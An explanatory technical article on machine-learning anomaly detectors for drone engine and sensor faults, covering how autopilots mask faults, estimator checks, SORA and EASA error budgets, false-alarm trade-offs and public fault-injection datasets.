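# Machine-learning anomaly detection for drone sensor health, and the safety case for flight-critical use

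## What a drone's health monitor does and what "flight-critical" means

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, relies on sensors that measure airspeed, altitude, rotation, position and, on some aircraft, the state of the engine. A health monitor is software that checks these readings, during or after a flight, for signs that some part has stopped working properly. Conventional monitors apply rules that engineers wrote, such as raising an alarm when a temperature passes a limit. Researchers also build monitors called anomaly detectors, which use machine learning to learn from recordings what normal flight looks like. They score how far current sensor data depart from normal flight, usually one window (a few seconds of data) at a time. How good a detector has to be depends on what its alarm triggers, which could be a workshop inspection, a warning on a remote pilot's screen, or an emergency landing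 that nobody on the ground approved.

*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), a collection of 1,396 real drone flights, defines a fault as a defect in some property of the system, an anomaly as a deviation in behaviour, and a failure as the loss of a function. A clogged fuel filter is a fault, a drop in airspeed at a throttle setting that normally maintains it is an anomaly, and an engine that no longer produces thrust is a failure. These can occur separately. A filter can clog slowly over many flights without causing a failure, and a gust can lower the airspeed of a drone that has no faults.

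Engineers also distinguish three tasks that are often lumped together as "diagnosis". Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds which part is at fault, and identification estimates how large the fault is. Detection alone is often not enough to choose an emergency response. For example, a drone should glide down if its engine has died, but it would lose height needlessly if it did so because of a blocked airspeed sensor.

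### An engine stops in cruise

When the engine stops on a small single-engine fixed-wing drone whose autopilot is holding altitude and an airspeed of 20 metres per second, what happens next depends mostly on the aircraft's energy. *Autonomous Emergency Landing for Fixed-Wing Aircraft with Energy Constrained Closed-Loop Prediction* (Deal, Nichols and Mazumdar, 2024) gives the energy per kilogram as ½V² + gh, where V is airspeed, h is height and g is the acceleration of gravity. The throttle adds energy and drag removes it. The elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, only exchanges height and speed for each other (FAA, *Airplane Flying Handbook*).

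Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses all thrust, and its wing produces ten times as much lift as the aircraft has drag. If it holds altitude, it slows by about one metre per second every second. If it stalls (its wing stops producing enough lift) at 12 metres per second, it has about eight seconds before that happens. If it holds its airspeed instead, it descends about two metres every second and stays under control all the way down.

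The readings can be misleading in the first seconds after an engine failure. Engine speed, where a sensor measures it, drops almost at once. Airspeed starts to fall, and the autopilot opens the throttle fully in response. The ground station typically displays the commanded throttle, so it can show 100 percent with a dead engine. Altitude hardly changes because the autopilot raises the nose to hold it. Pitch angle and elevator deflection rise slowly but stay within the range of an ordinary climb.

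Bauer (2023), in *A Modified Total Energy Control Scheme for Unmanned Aircraft*, flew this case with a twin-engined drone of about 11 kilograms. Both throttles were set to zero during a banked turn while the autopilot kept trying to hold altitude and speed. A control law that used the elevator to hold altitude pulled it to its limit and stalled the aircraft, just before the drone was 20 metres too low and the law would have switched to protecting airspeed. A law that balanced height against speed also stalled it, somewhat later. A third law, which used the elevator only to control airspeed, put the aircraft into a steady descent at 20 metres per second without any fault detection. Both stalls happened above the theoretical stall speed of 11 to 12 metres per second, possibly because of the turn.

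These are only a few flights of one aircraft, but they show that the choice of autopilot determines how urgently the drone needs a detector and what the failure looks like in the data. Under one control law, the drone loses speed at nearly constant height, while under another it loses height at constant speed. A detector trained on one of these patterns may not recognise the other.

An aircraft that can glide safely still needs a landing site within reach, and it has fewer to choose from as it loses height. Deal and colleagues cite US Airways Flight 1549, which lost thrust after a bird strike and made an emergency landing 210 seconds later. Identifying the failure took 35 seconds, long enough to rule out a return to the departure runway, and a later analysis estimated that the best site went out of range after 16 seconds. In their own tests on a small drone, the onboard computer took about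 3.5 seconds to plan a glide, during which the drone lost 5 of the 60 metres of height available. At that rate of descent, a detection delay (the time from the start of a failure to the alarm) of ten seconds would use up another 14 metres.

### How the autopilot hides a fault

A partial loss of engine power can stay hidden for a long time, unlike a complete engine stop. If the engine loses a fifth of its thrust, the autopilot opens the throttle further, and airspeed and altitude return to their set values. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states the general rule that feedback weakens the effect of a fault, making it harder to detect while a controller is compensating for it.

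*Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (Sconyers, Lee and colleagues, 2013) uses a simulated hovercraft to show how a feedback controller can hide a fault. The researchers recorded the motor commands from a healthy run through five target points, then replayed them with the left motor's thrust cut by 20 percent. The craft missed its targets, and the problem was obvious after the second one. When the feedback controller was allowed to correct the path, the craft reached the targets with the same damaged motor, so anyone looking only at the path would have judged it healthy.

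In such a case, the evidence is in the relation between command and response, because the drone needs more throttle than it should for its speed and height. A monitor can detect this using a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicted. It can also look for a coordinated deviation, a change across several sensors that is abnormal in combination though each reading may look normal alone. Kabaoglu and Sariel give the example of altitude rising while thrust falls. Either trend is common in normal flight, but together they contradict the physics of powered flight unless something else, such as rising air, is lifting the aircraft.

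### From sensors to failsafe

A chain of software connects a drone's sensors to any emergency response, and the arrangement is similar on large and small drones. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), a British military accident inquiry, describes it for a surveillance drone of up to 500 kilograms. Two navigation units, an airspeed system and sensors for the engine, fuel, oil and ice send data to a central computer with two redundant processors. The computer's software moves the control surfaces and controls the engine. Operators on the ground send commands to this computer, so they control the aircraft only indirectly.

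A state estimator uses raw sensor readings to estimate the aircraft's position, speed and orientation. The autopilot compares that estimate with the flight plan and commands the engine and control surfaces. A health monitor runs alongside them and can trigger a failsafe if it finds a serious problem. A failsafe is a preset response, such as gliding to a landing site, returning home or firing a parachute.

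The usual estimator is a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes an early version that later ones build on. The filter starts with data from the inertial measurement unit, a package of gyroscopes and accelerometers. It adds up rotation to get orientation, acceleration to get velocity, and velocity to get position. Small errors add up too, and after a few seconds the estimate is too inaccurate to fly on. When a satellite position arrives, the filter subtracts its predicted position from the measured one. The difference, called the innovation, is one kind of residual. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement.

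For a single quantity, the fraction is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (squared typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If the typical error is 2 metres for the prediction and 1 metre for the satellite fix, K is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and an innovation of 5 metres shifts the estimate by 4 metres. The full filter also tracks how errors in different quantities are correlated, so a position fix can correct velocity, orientation and sensor offsets.

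### What conventional monitors catch and miss

The simplest monitor checks a single reading against a limit, such as a minimum airspeed, a maximum engine temperature or a minimum battery voltage. Limits are simple and easy to verify. A limit on engine speed would quickly catch the stopped engine in the example, but it would miss a propeller that had come off a running engine. A limit on airspeed trips only once the aircraft is already too slow. In a crash log discussed under the title *Looks like AP3.5 GUIDED mode crashed my plane (solved by AP 3.5.2)*, a plane with a working engine began an automatic climb and fell below its minimum airspeed about a second later. The autopilot commanded maximum throttle, which would have had no effect with a dead engine. It also commanded a lower pitch, but the aircraft's actual pitch diverged from the command.

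Voting compares duplicate sensors. Garmin's *AHRS Alerts* describes cockpit systems in which a mismatch in attitude, heading, airspeed or altitude raises an alert and disconnects the autopilot. With only two sensors, a system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, so a majority vote needs at least three. The manual for PX4, another open-source autopilot, describes a more elaborate form, which runs several Kalman filters at once on different sensor combinations and uses a selector to pick the most consistent. With three or more inertial units, the selector can take the median, which isolates a bad gyroscope faster. By default, PX4 runs a single filter, which protects against a sensor that stops sending data but not against one that sends badly wrong data.

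Voting fails when one cause affects every sensor alike. *Avionics/flight instruments*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes a crewed aircraft that took off with the covers still on its pitot tubes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The crew did not recognise the slow rise in indicated airspeed as a sign of blockage. Comparing one covered tube with another would give little help. Voting among airspeed sensors also cannot reveal an engine fault, because three healthy sensors will give matching readings as the drone slows down.

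A third method uses the innovations, with the filter rejecting any measurement that is too far from its prediction. ArduPilot expresses this limit, called the gate, in standard deviations. In the example above, a gate of three standard deviations would be about 6.7 metres, so the filter would accept a position error of 5 metres and reject one of 10. Tightening the gate rejects more bad data but also more good data. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* reports the result as a ratio. The filter rejects the sensor when the ratio is above 1, and values below 0.3 are typical of good equipment. The gate can miss a sensor that drifts slowly, because the filter may adjust its estimate to each small error before the next arrives.

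These checks can also trigger a failsafe. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes one that triggers when any two of three error measures, for compass, position and velocity, stay above a threshold for one second. According to ArduPilot, a threshold of 0.8 to 1.0 lets a vehicle with a bad compass fly further off before it lands, while one as low as 0.6 can force a landing during aggressive manoeuvres. Every detector, whether or not it uses machine learning, has this trade-off between late alarms and false alarms.

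Innovation checks have a more basic limitation with the engine failure, because PX4's filter does not estimate engine thrust. It estimates orientation, velocity, position, sensor offsets, magnetic field, wind and terrain height. When the engine stops, the accelerometers measure the deceleration correctly, the satellite receiver's data agree, and the innovations can stay small. The estimator is working as intended and tracks the aircraft's motion accurately, even though the aircraft is about to stall.

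### Why engineers add learned detectors

Large aircraft handle many faults by carrying backup components. Small drones have little room or payload for them, but some duplication is possible. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) notes that the manufacturer MicroPilot launched a triple-redundant drone autopilot in 2010. A single-engine drone with such an autopilot would still have no backup for its engine.

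The classical alternative is a physical model that predicts how the aircraft should respond to each command. *Active Fault Tolerant Flight Control System Design* (2016) simulated a drone that lost 50 percent of its engine power in one run and 70 percent in another. The model-based monitor detected both faults within seconds and raised no alarm in a run without a fault. Three simulated runs are thin evidence, though, and real small drones are harder to model. Kabaoglu and Sariel cite incomplete models, unmodelled disturbances, and sensor errors that vary between units, for which manufacturers often publish only averages.

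Their third reason is that trouble can come from sensors, motors, power supply, structure, software, weather or poor light, and nobody can write a rule for every combination. A detector trained on normal flight doesn't need those rules, but its training recordings must cover normal flight broadly, or it will flag any unfamiliar manoeuvre. Recordings of real trouble are scarce. According to Kabaoglu and Sariel, hundreds of flights may pass before one natural anomaly occurs.

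An engine-speed sensor, where one fits, is often a better first purchase than a trained model, because a simple limit on its output is far easier to verify. Many detectors have to work without one. For *ALFA*, a widely used set of test flights, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) disabled the single electric engine of a plane with a 2-metre wingspan while it flew autonomously. They list commanded and measured airspeed, roll, pitch and velocity among the signals useful for detection, but not engine speed. A detector built on those signals has to infer the engine failure from the aircraft's motion.

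### Three uses, and what makes one flight-critical

The same detector can be used in three ways. The first is maintenance review, in which an engineer runs it over the flight log after landing. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection. If the detector misses a fault, the aircraft is no worse off than it would be without the detector, provided nobody has cut back other checks because of it.

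An advisory detector warns a remote pilot, who decides what to do. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*, an MQ-9A drone suffered a propulsion anomaly in 2023, about nine and a half hours into its flight. The engine exceeded its operating limits, the crew shut it down, and the aircraft came down in the sea. A correct warning cannot restore thrust, but it can give the pilot more time to choose where to descend, as long as the pilot notices it and the radio link holds.

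When the response is automatic, the alarm itself triggers a failsafe. Isolation then becomes essential, because a preset response suits a particular problem. In 2006 the crew of a Predator B over Arizona shut the fuel valve by mistake while switching control between consoles, and the NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that this caused a total loss of engine power. According to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, the aircraft then began to fly its lost-link profile, the routine for a broken radio connection, while descending without power. It also switched off the transponder that made it visible to air traffic control, to save its battery.

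A function is flight-critical if an error in it can itself lead to loss of control or harm to people. The Defence Safety Authority applies the term to the computer that flies Watchkeeper. The Authority cites the software standard DO-178B, which requires more rigorous development for software whose errors would have worse consequences. Its levels run from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect. Watchkeeper's manufacturers were working to level B, which covers failures with a large negative effect on safety or performance.

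By this test, whether a detector is flight-critical depends on how its output is used. A detector that only analyses logs after a flight cannot cause a crash. If the same program can stop the engine and fire a parachute, a false alarm over a road can injure someone. A detector that only advises the pilot falls in between, and is closer to flight-critical when the pilot has no other way to notice the failure or no time to question the warning.

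Anyone who wants to use the detector in a flight-critical role has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use covers the airframe, the weather, the manoeuvres and the action that follows an alarm. A safety case for using the detector to review logs therefore gives almost no support for using it to trigger a parachute, even if the code is the same.

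## Setting the error rates: what a missed failure and a false alarm cost

Engineers can't test a requirement such as "detect engine failure" until a hazard analysis gives it numerical limits. Analysts list the ways the function can go wrong, work out how each would affect the aircraft and people below, and limit how often each may happen. An engine-failure detector can fail to raise an alarm after the engine stops, raise it too late for the response to work, or raise it while the engine is running normally. The first two count toward the missed-detection probability, which is the share of real failures that the detector does not flag in time to act. The analysis must therefore also set a maximum detection delay. The third counts toward the false-alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms per flight hour.

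The two errors have different consequences in each of the detector's three uses.

| Use of the detector | Missed or late alarm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance review | The fault stays in the aircraft until another check finds it or the part fails in flight | Mechanics inspect or replace a healthy part, and the drone loses flying time |
| Warning to a remote pilot | The pilot learns of the failure from falling speed or height, with fewer landing sites in reach | The pilot lands for no reason, and takes the next alarm less seriously |
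| Automatic failsafe | The drone stalls, or comes down wherever its course takes it | A healthy drone makes a forced landing, or descends by parachute onto whoever is below |

When a large drone crashes, the aircraft itself can be most of the loss. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* puts the loss at $23.6 million for an MQ-9A that hit the ground in August 2025, on its first flight after an engine change. The crash injured nobody. The small drone in the running example costs far less, and most of the harm from a bad landing would be to anyone it hits.

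False alarms are a recognised hazard in crewed aviation too. The FAA's *2nd Technical Report on Propulsion System and APU-Related Aircraft Safety Hazards* lists false or misleading indications as a separate category, alongside engine separation and tailpipe fires.

### How long the detector can take

A gliding aircraft's remaining flight time is proportional to its height. The example drone sinks at about two metres per second, so from 120 metres it can glide for about a minute and cover about 1,200 metres in still air. At the sink rate in Deal and colleagues' tests, their drone would take about 42 seconds to descend through its 60 metres of usable height.

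The detector can use only a small part of that time. Suppose the only safe field is 600 metres behind the drone. The glide back takes 60 metres of height, and the turn might take another 20 (an assumed figure), which leaves 40 metres to spare. During each second of delay, the drone loses 2 metres of height and flies 20 metres further from the field, which adds 2 metres to the height required for the glide. The spare height therefore shrinks by 4 metres per second and runs out after 10 seconds. If the onboard computer takes 3.5 seconds to plan the glide, as it did in Deal's tests, the detector has about 6.5 seconds.

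If the autopilot holds altitude in the meantime, the drone stalls after about eight seconds, so the limit is similar. If the field were straight ahead, a delay would do almost no harm as long as the drone kept its gliding speed. The analyst has to set the maximum delay for the worst position the flight plan permits, and changing the flight plan is sometimes easier than changing the detector.

A multirotor cannot glide. One with six or eight rotors can often stay level if one fails, but a standard quadcopter that loses a motor usually starts to tip and spin at once, because three rotors cannot balance tilt and rotation together. Assuming free fall without air resistance, it hits the ground in 3.5 seconds from 60 metres and 4.9 seconds from 120 metres. If we also assume that a parachute needs 30 metres to open, a quadcopter at 60 metres has about 2.5 seconds for detection and release together,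 and one at 30 metres has no time. A detector that needs a window of several seconds is too slow for this job, however accurate it is, though it might be just fast enough for the fixed-wing drone.

### How many failures it may miss

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here that event is an unhandled engine failure, which happens when the engine fails and either the detector misses the failure or the response to the alarm doesn't work.

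Assume that the engine fails once per 1,000 flight hours and that the operator will accept one unhandled failure per 100,000 hours. Both are round numbers chosen for the example, not measurements. If the response always works, the largest acceptable missed-detection probability m follows from

0.001 × m = 0.00001, so m = 0.01.

The detector may miss at most 1 percent of engine failures, and that limit also has to cover everything else that can go wrong after the engine stops. If half a percent of the emergency glides end badly, the detector may miss only about half a percent of failures. If 5 percent of the route lies out of gliding range of any safe site, the risk is already five times the limit, even if the detector makes no errors. The operator could fix that by changing the route, but not by improving the model.

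The detector can also stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose that happens once per 1,000 flight hours, and a check every 10 hours finds it. Each failure then lasts 5 hours on average, or 0.5 percent of all flying, which uses up half the budget. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, calls this a latent failure. Its *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), which covers high-risk drones, discourages reliance on periodic checks where reliable monitoring could reveal such a failure.

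The multiplication can understate the risk when failures share a cause. On an electric drone, one battery fault could stop the motor and cut power to the detector. The 1 percent therefore has to hold across all kinds of real engine failures, including those that damage the detector or its sensors.

The engine-failure rate affects the answer as much as the detector does, but it is poorly known. When British accident investigators asked for data on piston engines in light aircraft, the FAA replied that gross under-reporting left no reliable figures. It estimated between one in-flight shutdown per 1,000 hours and one per 10,000. One reason for the gap in the American data, according to Flying magazine, is that the NTSB's definition of an accident excludes failures that damage only the engine. The detector in the example is allowed to miss 10 percent of failures if the true rate is one per 10,000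 hours, but only 0.1 percent if a cheap drone engine fails once per 100 hours.

Published drone figures mostly count lost aircraft, not failed engines. The U.S. Air Force lost Predators from all causes at a rate of 14.2 per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to 2005, or about one per 7,000 hours. Some analysts instead build an estimate from the failure rates of individual parts. *Assessment of the probability of drone loss* (Mailland, 2025) does this for a multirotor under 25 kilograms with no backup components, using hourly failure rates for a military setting.

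Some recent civil figures look much better. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that DCRO, a Dutch drone association, analyzed more than 1.4 million logged flight hours. Drones left their planned area about once per 100,000 hours, while regulators had assumed once per 1,000. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), the manufacturer DJI gave an average probability of 1.75 in 100,000 for several of its professional models.

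These numbers are weak evidence about engines, however. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) counts a flyaway only when a drone leaves its planned volume through loss of control and the flight ends outside it. A quadcopter that loses a motor and drops straight down isn't counted. The flights also came from trained operators who follow strict maintenance and have an interest in lighter rules.

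### Where the budget comes from

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method regulators use to set the budget assumed in the fault tree. It applies to drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full aircraft certification. JARUS (2024), a group of national aviation authorities, released edition 2.5, and EASA adopted it in September 2025. Finland's regulator, Traficom (2026), has required that edition for new applications since 31 March 2026. Britain has its own version, and its latest revision took effect on 1 October 2026, according to sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026). JARUS has also announced version 3.0. It hoped to bring that version to a decision within 12 to 15 months of the plenary session covered in Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS plenary session discusses SORA 3.0 and regulation harmonisation*.

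SORA starts from a limit on deaths, which EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, with separate targets for mid-air collisions. The limit is the same for every operation, but the chance that a crash will kill someone depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. The operator combines this ground risk with the risk of meeting other aircraft to find the operation's Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. Each level has a maximum rate for "loss of control of the operation", which covers crashes, departures from the planned volume and unplanned flight terminations.

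*AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper in the register of Transpordiamet, the Estonian transport authority, gives the rate for SAIL II. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024) gives the figures for SAIL IV. The figures for SAIL V and VI come from EASA's *Comment-Response Document* on its draft guidance for those levels. A commenter in the same document gives the ratio for SAIL III.

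| SAIL | Allowed losses of control | Losses of control per expected death | Part allowed for technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 per 100 hours | 10,000 | |
| III | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1,000 | |
| IV | 1 per 10,000 hours | 100 | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| V | 1 per 100,000 hours | 10 | 1 per million hours |
| VI | 1 per million hours | 1 | 1 per 10 million hours |

The example budget of one unhandled engine failure per 100,000 hours equals the whole technical allowance at SAIL IV, so it would leave nothing for failures of the flight computer, the control surfaces or the radio link. If engine failures get a fifth of the allowance, the detector can miss at most 0.2 percent of them. EASA requires this calculation at SAIL IV only if a qualitative assessment is inconclusive, but a designer still needs a numerical target.

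The choice of response also changes the calculation. EASA counts an emergency that ends in a parachute release as a loss of control, even if the release was correct. If the engine fails once per 1,000 hours and the drone releases its parachute every time, the rate of loss of control is 100 times the SAIL IV technical allowance, even with a perfect detector. The parachute is credited separately for reducing the harm of a crash, which lowers the SAIL that the operation needs. SORA defines loss of control as a situation that no contingency procedure could handle, or one whose outcome depends largely on luck, so an operator could argue that a planned, rehearsed glide to a prepared site does not count.

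At SAIL V and VI, EASA also limits how often a failure condition may occur, according to its severity. A failure with no safety effect needs no limit, and good industry practice is enough for a minor one, such as one that forces a change of flight plan. At SAIL V, a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins and raises the crew's workload, may occur at most once per 10,000 hours. A hazardous failure, which may destroy the drone but is unlikely to kill anyone, is limited to one per 100,000 hours. A catastrophic failure, which is likely to kill at least one person, is limited to one per 10 million hours. At SAIL VI, the hazardous and catastrophic limits are ten times stricter.

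The same event can fall into different classes. At SAIL IV, EASA generally treats a crash as hazardous, because it expects only one in a hundred to be fatal. But it treats a failure that both brings the drone down and disables the equipment meant to soften the crash as catastrophic. At SAIL V, a crash inside the planned volume is catastrophic unless the operator can show otherwise, for instance because the crash would happen over a closed landing area. If an engine fails once per 1,000 hours, a limit of one per 10 million hours means the detector and the response together may fail only once in 10,000 engine failures.

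EASA bases the limit for a catastrophic failure on two conventional assumptions, that technical faults cause 10 percent of losses of control and that a drone has ten separate failure conditions that could kill. It therefore divides SAIL V's rate of one loss of control per 100,000 hours by ten twice, which gives one per 10 million hours for each condition. Several commenters called the limits arbitrary and stricter than those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that the rules for crewed aircraft mainly protect the people on board, while a drone's limits protect people on the ground. It accepted that technical failures may account for a higher share of drone losses, since drones are more automated, but said it had no data to support another figure. If the true share were 30 percent, the allowance for technical failures would triple, so these numbers are design targets and not measurements of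 risk.

At these levels, a drone must meet a numerical target, and EASA's *Special Condition Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* also rules out any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure. A single-engine drone over a town meets that rule only if something other than the engine prevents deaths when the engine fails. If the drone relies on a detector and a glide for this, the proof of compliance has to cover the detector.

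### A separate budget for false alarms

A detector that catches every engine failure could still be too dangerous to use, because it monitors about 1,000 hours of normal flight for every hour-long flight in which the engine fails, and it could raise a false alarm in any of those hours. False alarms therefore need their own limit, based on the harm the response to an alarm does to a healthy aircraft.

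EASA counts an erroneous parachute release as a loss of control. If the designer reserves a tenth of the SAIL IV technical allowance for it, the limit is one false release per million hours. EASA says applicants at SAIL V and VI should treat accidental activation of a flight termination system, which is designed to end the flight deliberately, as catastrophic if it happens inside the planned volume. The limit at SAIL V is then one accidental activation per 10 million hours.

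A false alarm that starts a glide to a prepared field does less harm, so its limit can be looser. If one such landing in 1,000 kills somebody, and false alarms may account for a tenth of SORA's limit of one death per million hours, the detector may cause one unneeded landing per 10,000 hours. At one unneeded landing every 10 hours, the expected toll would be one death per 10,000 hours, a hundred times SORA's limit for all causes.

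These limits are hard to compare with results that count windows instead of hours. A detector that scores separate two-second windows makes 1,800 decisions per flight hour. If it classifies 99 percent of normal windows correctly, it flags 18 windows an hour on a healthy drone. To raise one false alarm per 10,000 hours, it could flag only one normal window in 18 million. Designers usually make up part of this difference by requiring several suspicious windows in a row, which reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay.

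### Why most alarms can be false, and what that does to trust

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the engine fails once per 1,000 hours, the detector catches 99 percent of failures, and it raises one false alarm every 10 hours. Over 1,000 hours it produces about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general,

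share of real alarms = (failure rate × detection probability) / (failure rate × detection probability + false-alarm rate).

Catching every failure would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to about one per 1,000 hours, and for nine in ten to be real, it must fall to about one per 9,000. A more reliable engine requires an even lower rate. If it fails only once per 10,000 hours, then with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, about 10 in 11 alarms are false.

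Maintenance of crewed aircraft has the same problem. In 2026 Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* described maintenance companies adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. An industry specialist quoted by Air International (2023) warned of unnecessary maintenance, and of parts that mechanics remove early and a workshop then returns as "no fault found". The alarm may still have been correct in such cases, because the workshop may be unable to detect a fault that early. This makes the actual false-alarm rate hard to establish, and a mechanic who sees enough of these results has good reason to doubt the next alert.

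If a pilot loses trust in a detector's alarms, the failures the pilot doesn't act on count against the missed-detection budget too. Suppose the detector catches 99 percent of engine failures but the pilot acts in time on only 90 percent of real alarms. Together they handle about 89 percent of failures, and the remaining 11 percent is eleven times the 1 percent that the fault tree allowed. The 90 percent is an assumption, but the two rates multiply whatever their values. A designer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch a few more failures can therefore end up with fewer handled, because the extra false alarms make the pilot less likely to act on real ones.

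EASA's guidance for SAIL V and VI lets an applicant take credit for a pilot's corrective action, but the applicant must show that the pilot can notice the failure and respond in time. The evidence covers the quality and amount of information on the screen, reaction time, training and workload. The task must not require exceptional skill. An applicant would find it hard to defend the quality of the information if 99 of the last 100 alarms were false.

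### When the evidence justifies acting

The budgets limit how often each error may occur over many flights. In any one flight, the software has to choose between acting and carrying on, given the latest sensor data. Let C_false be the cost of acting when the engine is healthy, and C_miss the extra cost of not acting when it has failed. Acting has an expected cost of C_false times the probability that there is no fault. Not acting has an expected cost of C_miss times the probability that there is one. Acting is cheaper when

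P(fault | data) / P(no fault | data) > C_false / C_miss.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds of a fault before anyone looked at the data, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of seeing these data with a failed engine divided by the probability of seeing them with a healthy one. Moving the prior odds to the other side gives the decision rule. Act when

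likelihood ratio > (C_false / C_miss) × (prior odds against a fault).

Engine failures are rare, so a detector needs strong evidence before it acts. With one failure per 1,000 hours, the chance that the engine has failed within the last ten seconds is about 1 in 360,000. If an unneeded glide landing is a twentieth as bad as a missed failure, a glide landing is justified only when the data are at least 18,000 times more likely with a dead engine than with a healthy one. A false warning on the pilot's screen might be only a ten-thousandth as bad as a missed failure, and a ratio of 36 is then enough. If a false parachute release over a road would be as bad as a missed failure, the ratio has to reach 360,000. One detector can therefore need three thresholds, with the warning set to trigger well before any automatic action.

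Several weak signs can combine into a large ratio. If full throttle, falling airspeed and lost height were each 30 times more likely after an engine failure, and were independent, their combined ratio would be 27,000. On a real aircraft they are not independent, because sinking air can cause all three at once on a healthy drone. Multiplying the ratios would therefore overstate the evidence, possibly by a large factor.

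The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Another second of data may show whether the failure is real, but waiting uses up 4 metres of spare height on the fixed-wing drone with a field behind it, and on a falling quadcopter it may leave it too late to open the parachute. The harm from each error also depends on where the drone is, so the same evidence could justify opening a parachute over an empty field but not over a motorway.

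A rule based on average cost could also allow regular harm to bystanders if it saved enough aircraft, but SORA's limit on deaths does not permit that trade. A designer should first find the thresholds that meet both error budgets within the maximum delay, then use cost to choose among them. If no threshold qualifies, the operator can have the alarm trigger a milder response, such as a warning to the pilot, or fly where fewer people live.

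## Collecting flight data that contains failures

Any operator can record the normal flights that teach a detector what to expect. Recordings of failures are much harder to get, and the builder needs them to set the alarm threshold and check that the detector works. At the rate assumed earlier, one engine failure per 1,000 flight hours, an operator would have to fly about 23,000 hours to record 23 failures. Keipour and colleagues recorded 23 for ALFA in less than 80 minutes of flight by switching the engine off in the air.

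Most public datasets rely on fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults. This is risky, so researchers tend to choose faults that the aircraft will survive. In the ALFA flights, a safety pilot could take over at any moment, which restored the engine, and the team left out faults such as an elevator stuck fully down. *RflyMAD* (Le, Jin and colleagues, 2023) includes fewer severe faults in its real flights than in its simulations because of the cost. Both datasets therefore contain few of the failures that leave the least time to react.

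An injected fault can also lack the side effects of a real one. In ALFA's engine failures, modified autopilot software disables the motor, but the motor, propeller and battery all stay healthy. A motor with a failing bearing might shake the airframe or draw extra current for minutes before it seizes, and a failing battery could disturb the sensors as well as the motor. Because ALFA's data don't include those signs, a detector tuned on them might do worse on a real failure, where the data are different, or better, because a real failure gives more warning. Testing on ALFA cannot show which is true.

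Injecting failures can also leave traces in the log that make detection too easy. *UAV sensor failures dataset* (Ahmad and Akram, 2024) describes BASiC, a set of simulated flights in which a command disables one sensor partway through. When the satellite receiver fails, its logged status drops from 6 to 1, and when the compass fails, its health flag drops from 1 to 0. A detector that receives these columns can score perfectly by copying a flag, without learning to detect a sensor that sends wrong data while its flag still reads healthy. ALFA may have a similar problem. *Diffuse to Detect* (2025) lists the autopilot's throttle output among the ALFA channels it uses. If the modified software logs a zero there when it disables the engine, a detector could identify the failure from that value alone. A builder should plot every channel around the moment of injection and remove any that record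 the injection itself.

### What the public datasets contain

Kabaoglu and Sariel compared eleven drone datasets and found that only their own, UAV-SEAD, consists solely of naturally occurring faults. Several of the others focus on propellers, which are cheap to damage on purpose. Liew, Li and colleagues released a small indoor dataset of this kind in 2025, in *Development and Sharing of a Multi-Modal Indoor UAV Dataset for PHM Research*. Ismail, Elshaar and colleagues published a larger one the same year, in *DronePropA*.

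| Dataset | Aircraft | Size | Faults or anomalies | How they arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA, Keipour and colleagues | One fixed-wing plane | 47 real flights, with 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes after a fault | 23 full engine failures, 14 control-surface faults, 10 flights without a fault | Software command in flight |
| UAV-SEAD, Kabaoglu and Sariel | Quadcopters in six configurations | 1,396 real flights, over 52 hours | Errors in estimated position or altitude, mechanical and electrical trouble | Naturally |
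| BASiC, Ahmad and Akram | Simulated multicopter | 70 simulated flights, over 7 hours | Loss of satellite position, remote control, accelerometer, gyroscope, compass or barometer | Command to the simulator |
| RflyMAD, Le and colleagues | Three sizes of quadcopter, real and simulated | 497 real and 5,132 simulated flights | 11 types in simulation and 7 in real flight, mostly motors, propellers and sensors | Simulator settings, or modified autopilot software |
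| Tokyo indoor set, Liew and colleagues | Quadcopter | 17 real flights of about a minute | Unbalanced or cracked propeller | Damaged before take-off |
| DronePropA, Ismail and colleagues | Quadcopter | 130 real flights | Propeller damage of graded severity | Damaged on purpose |

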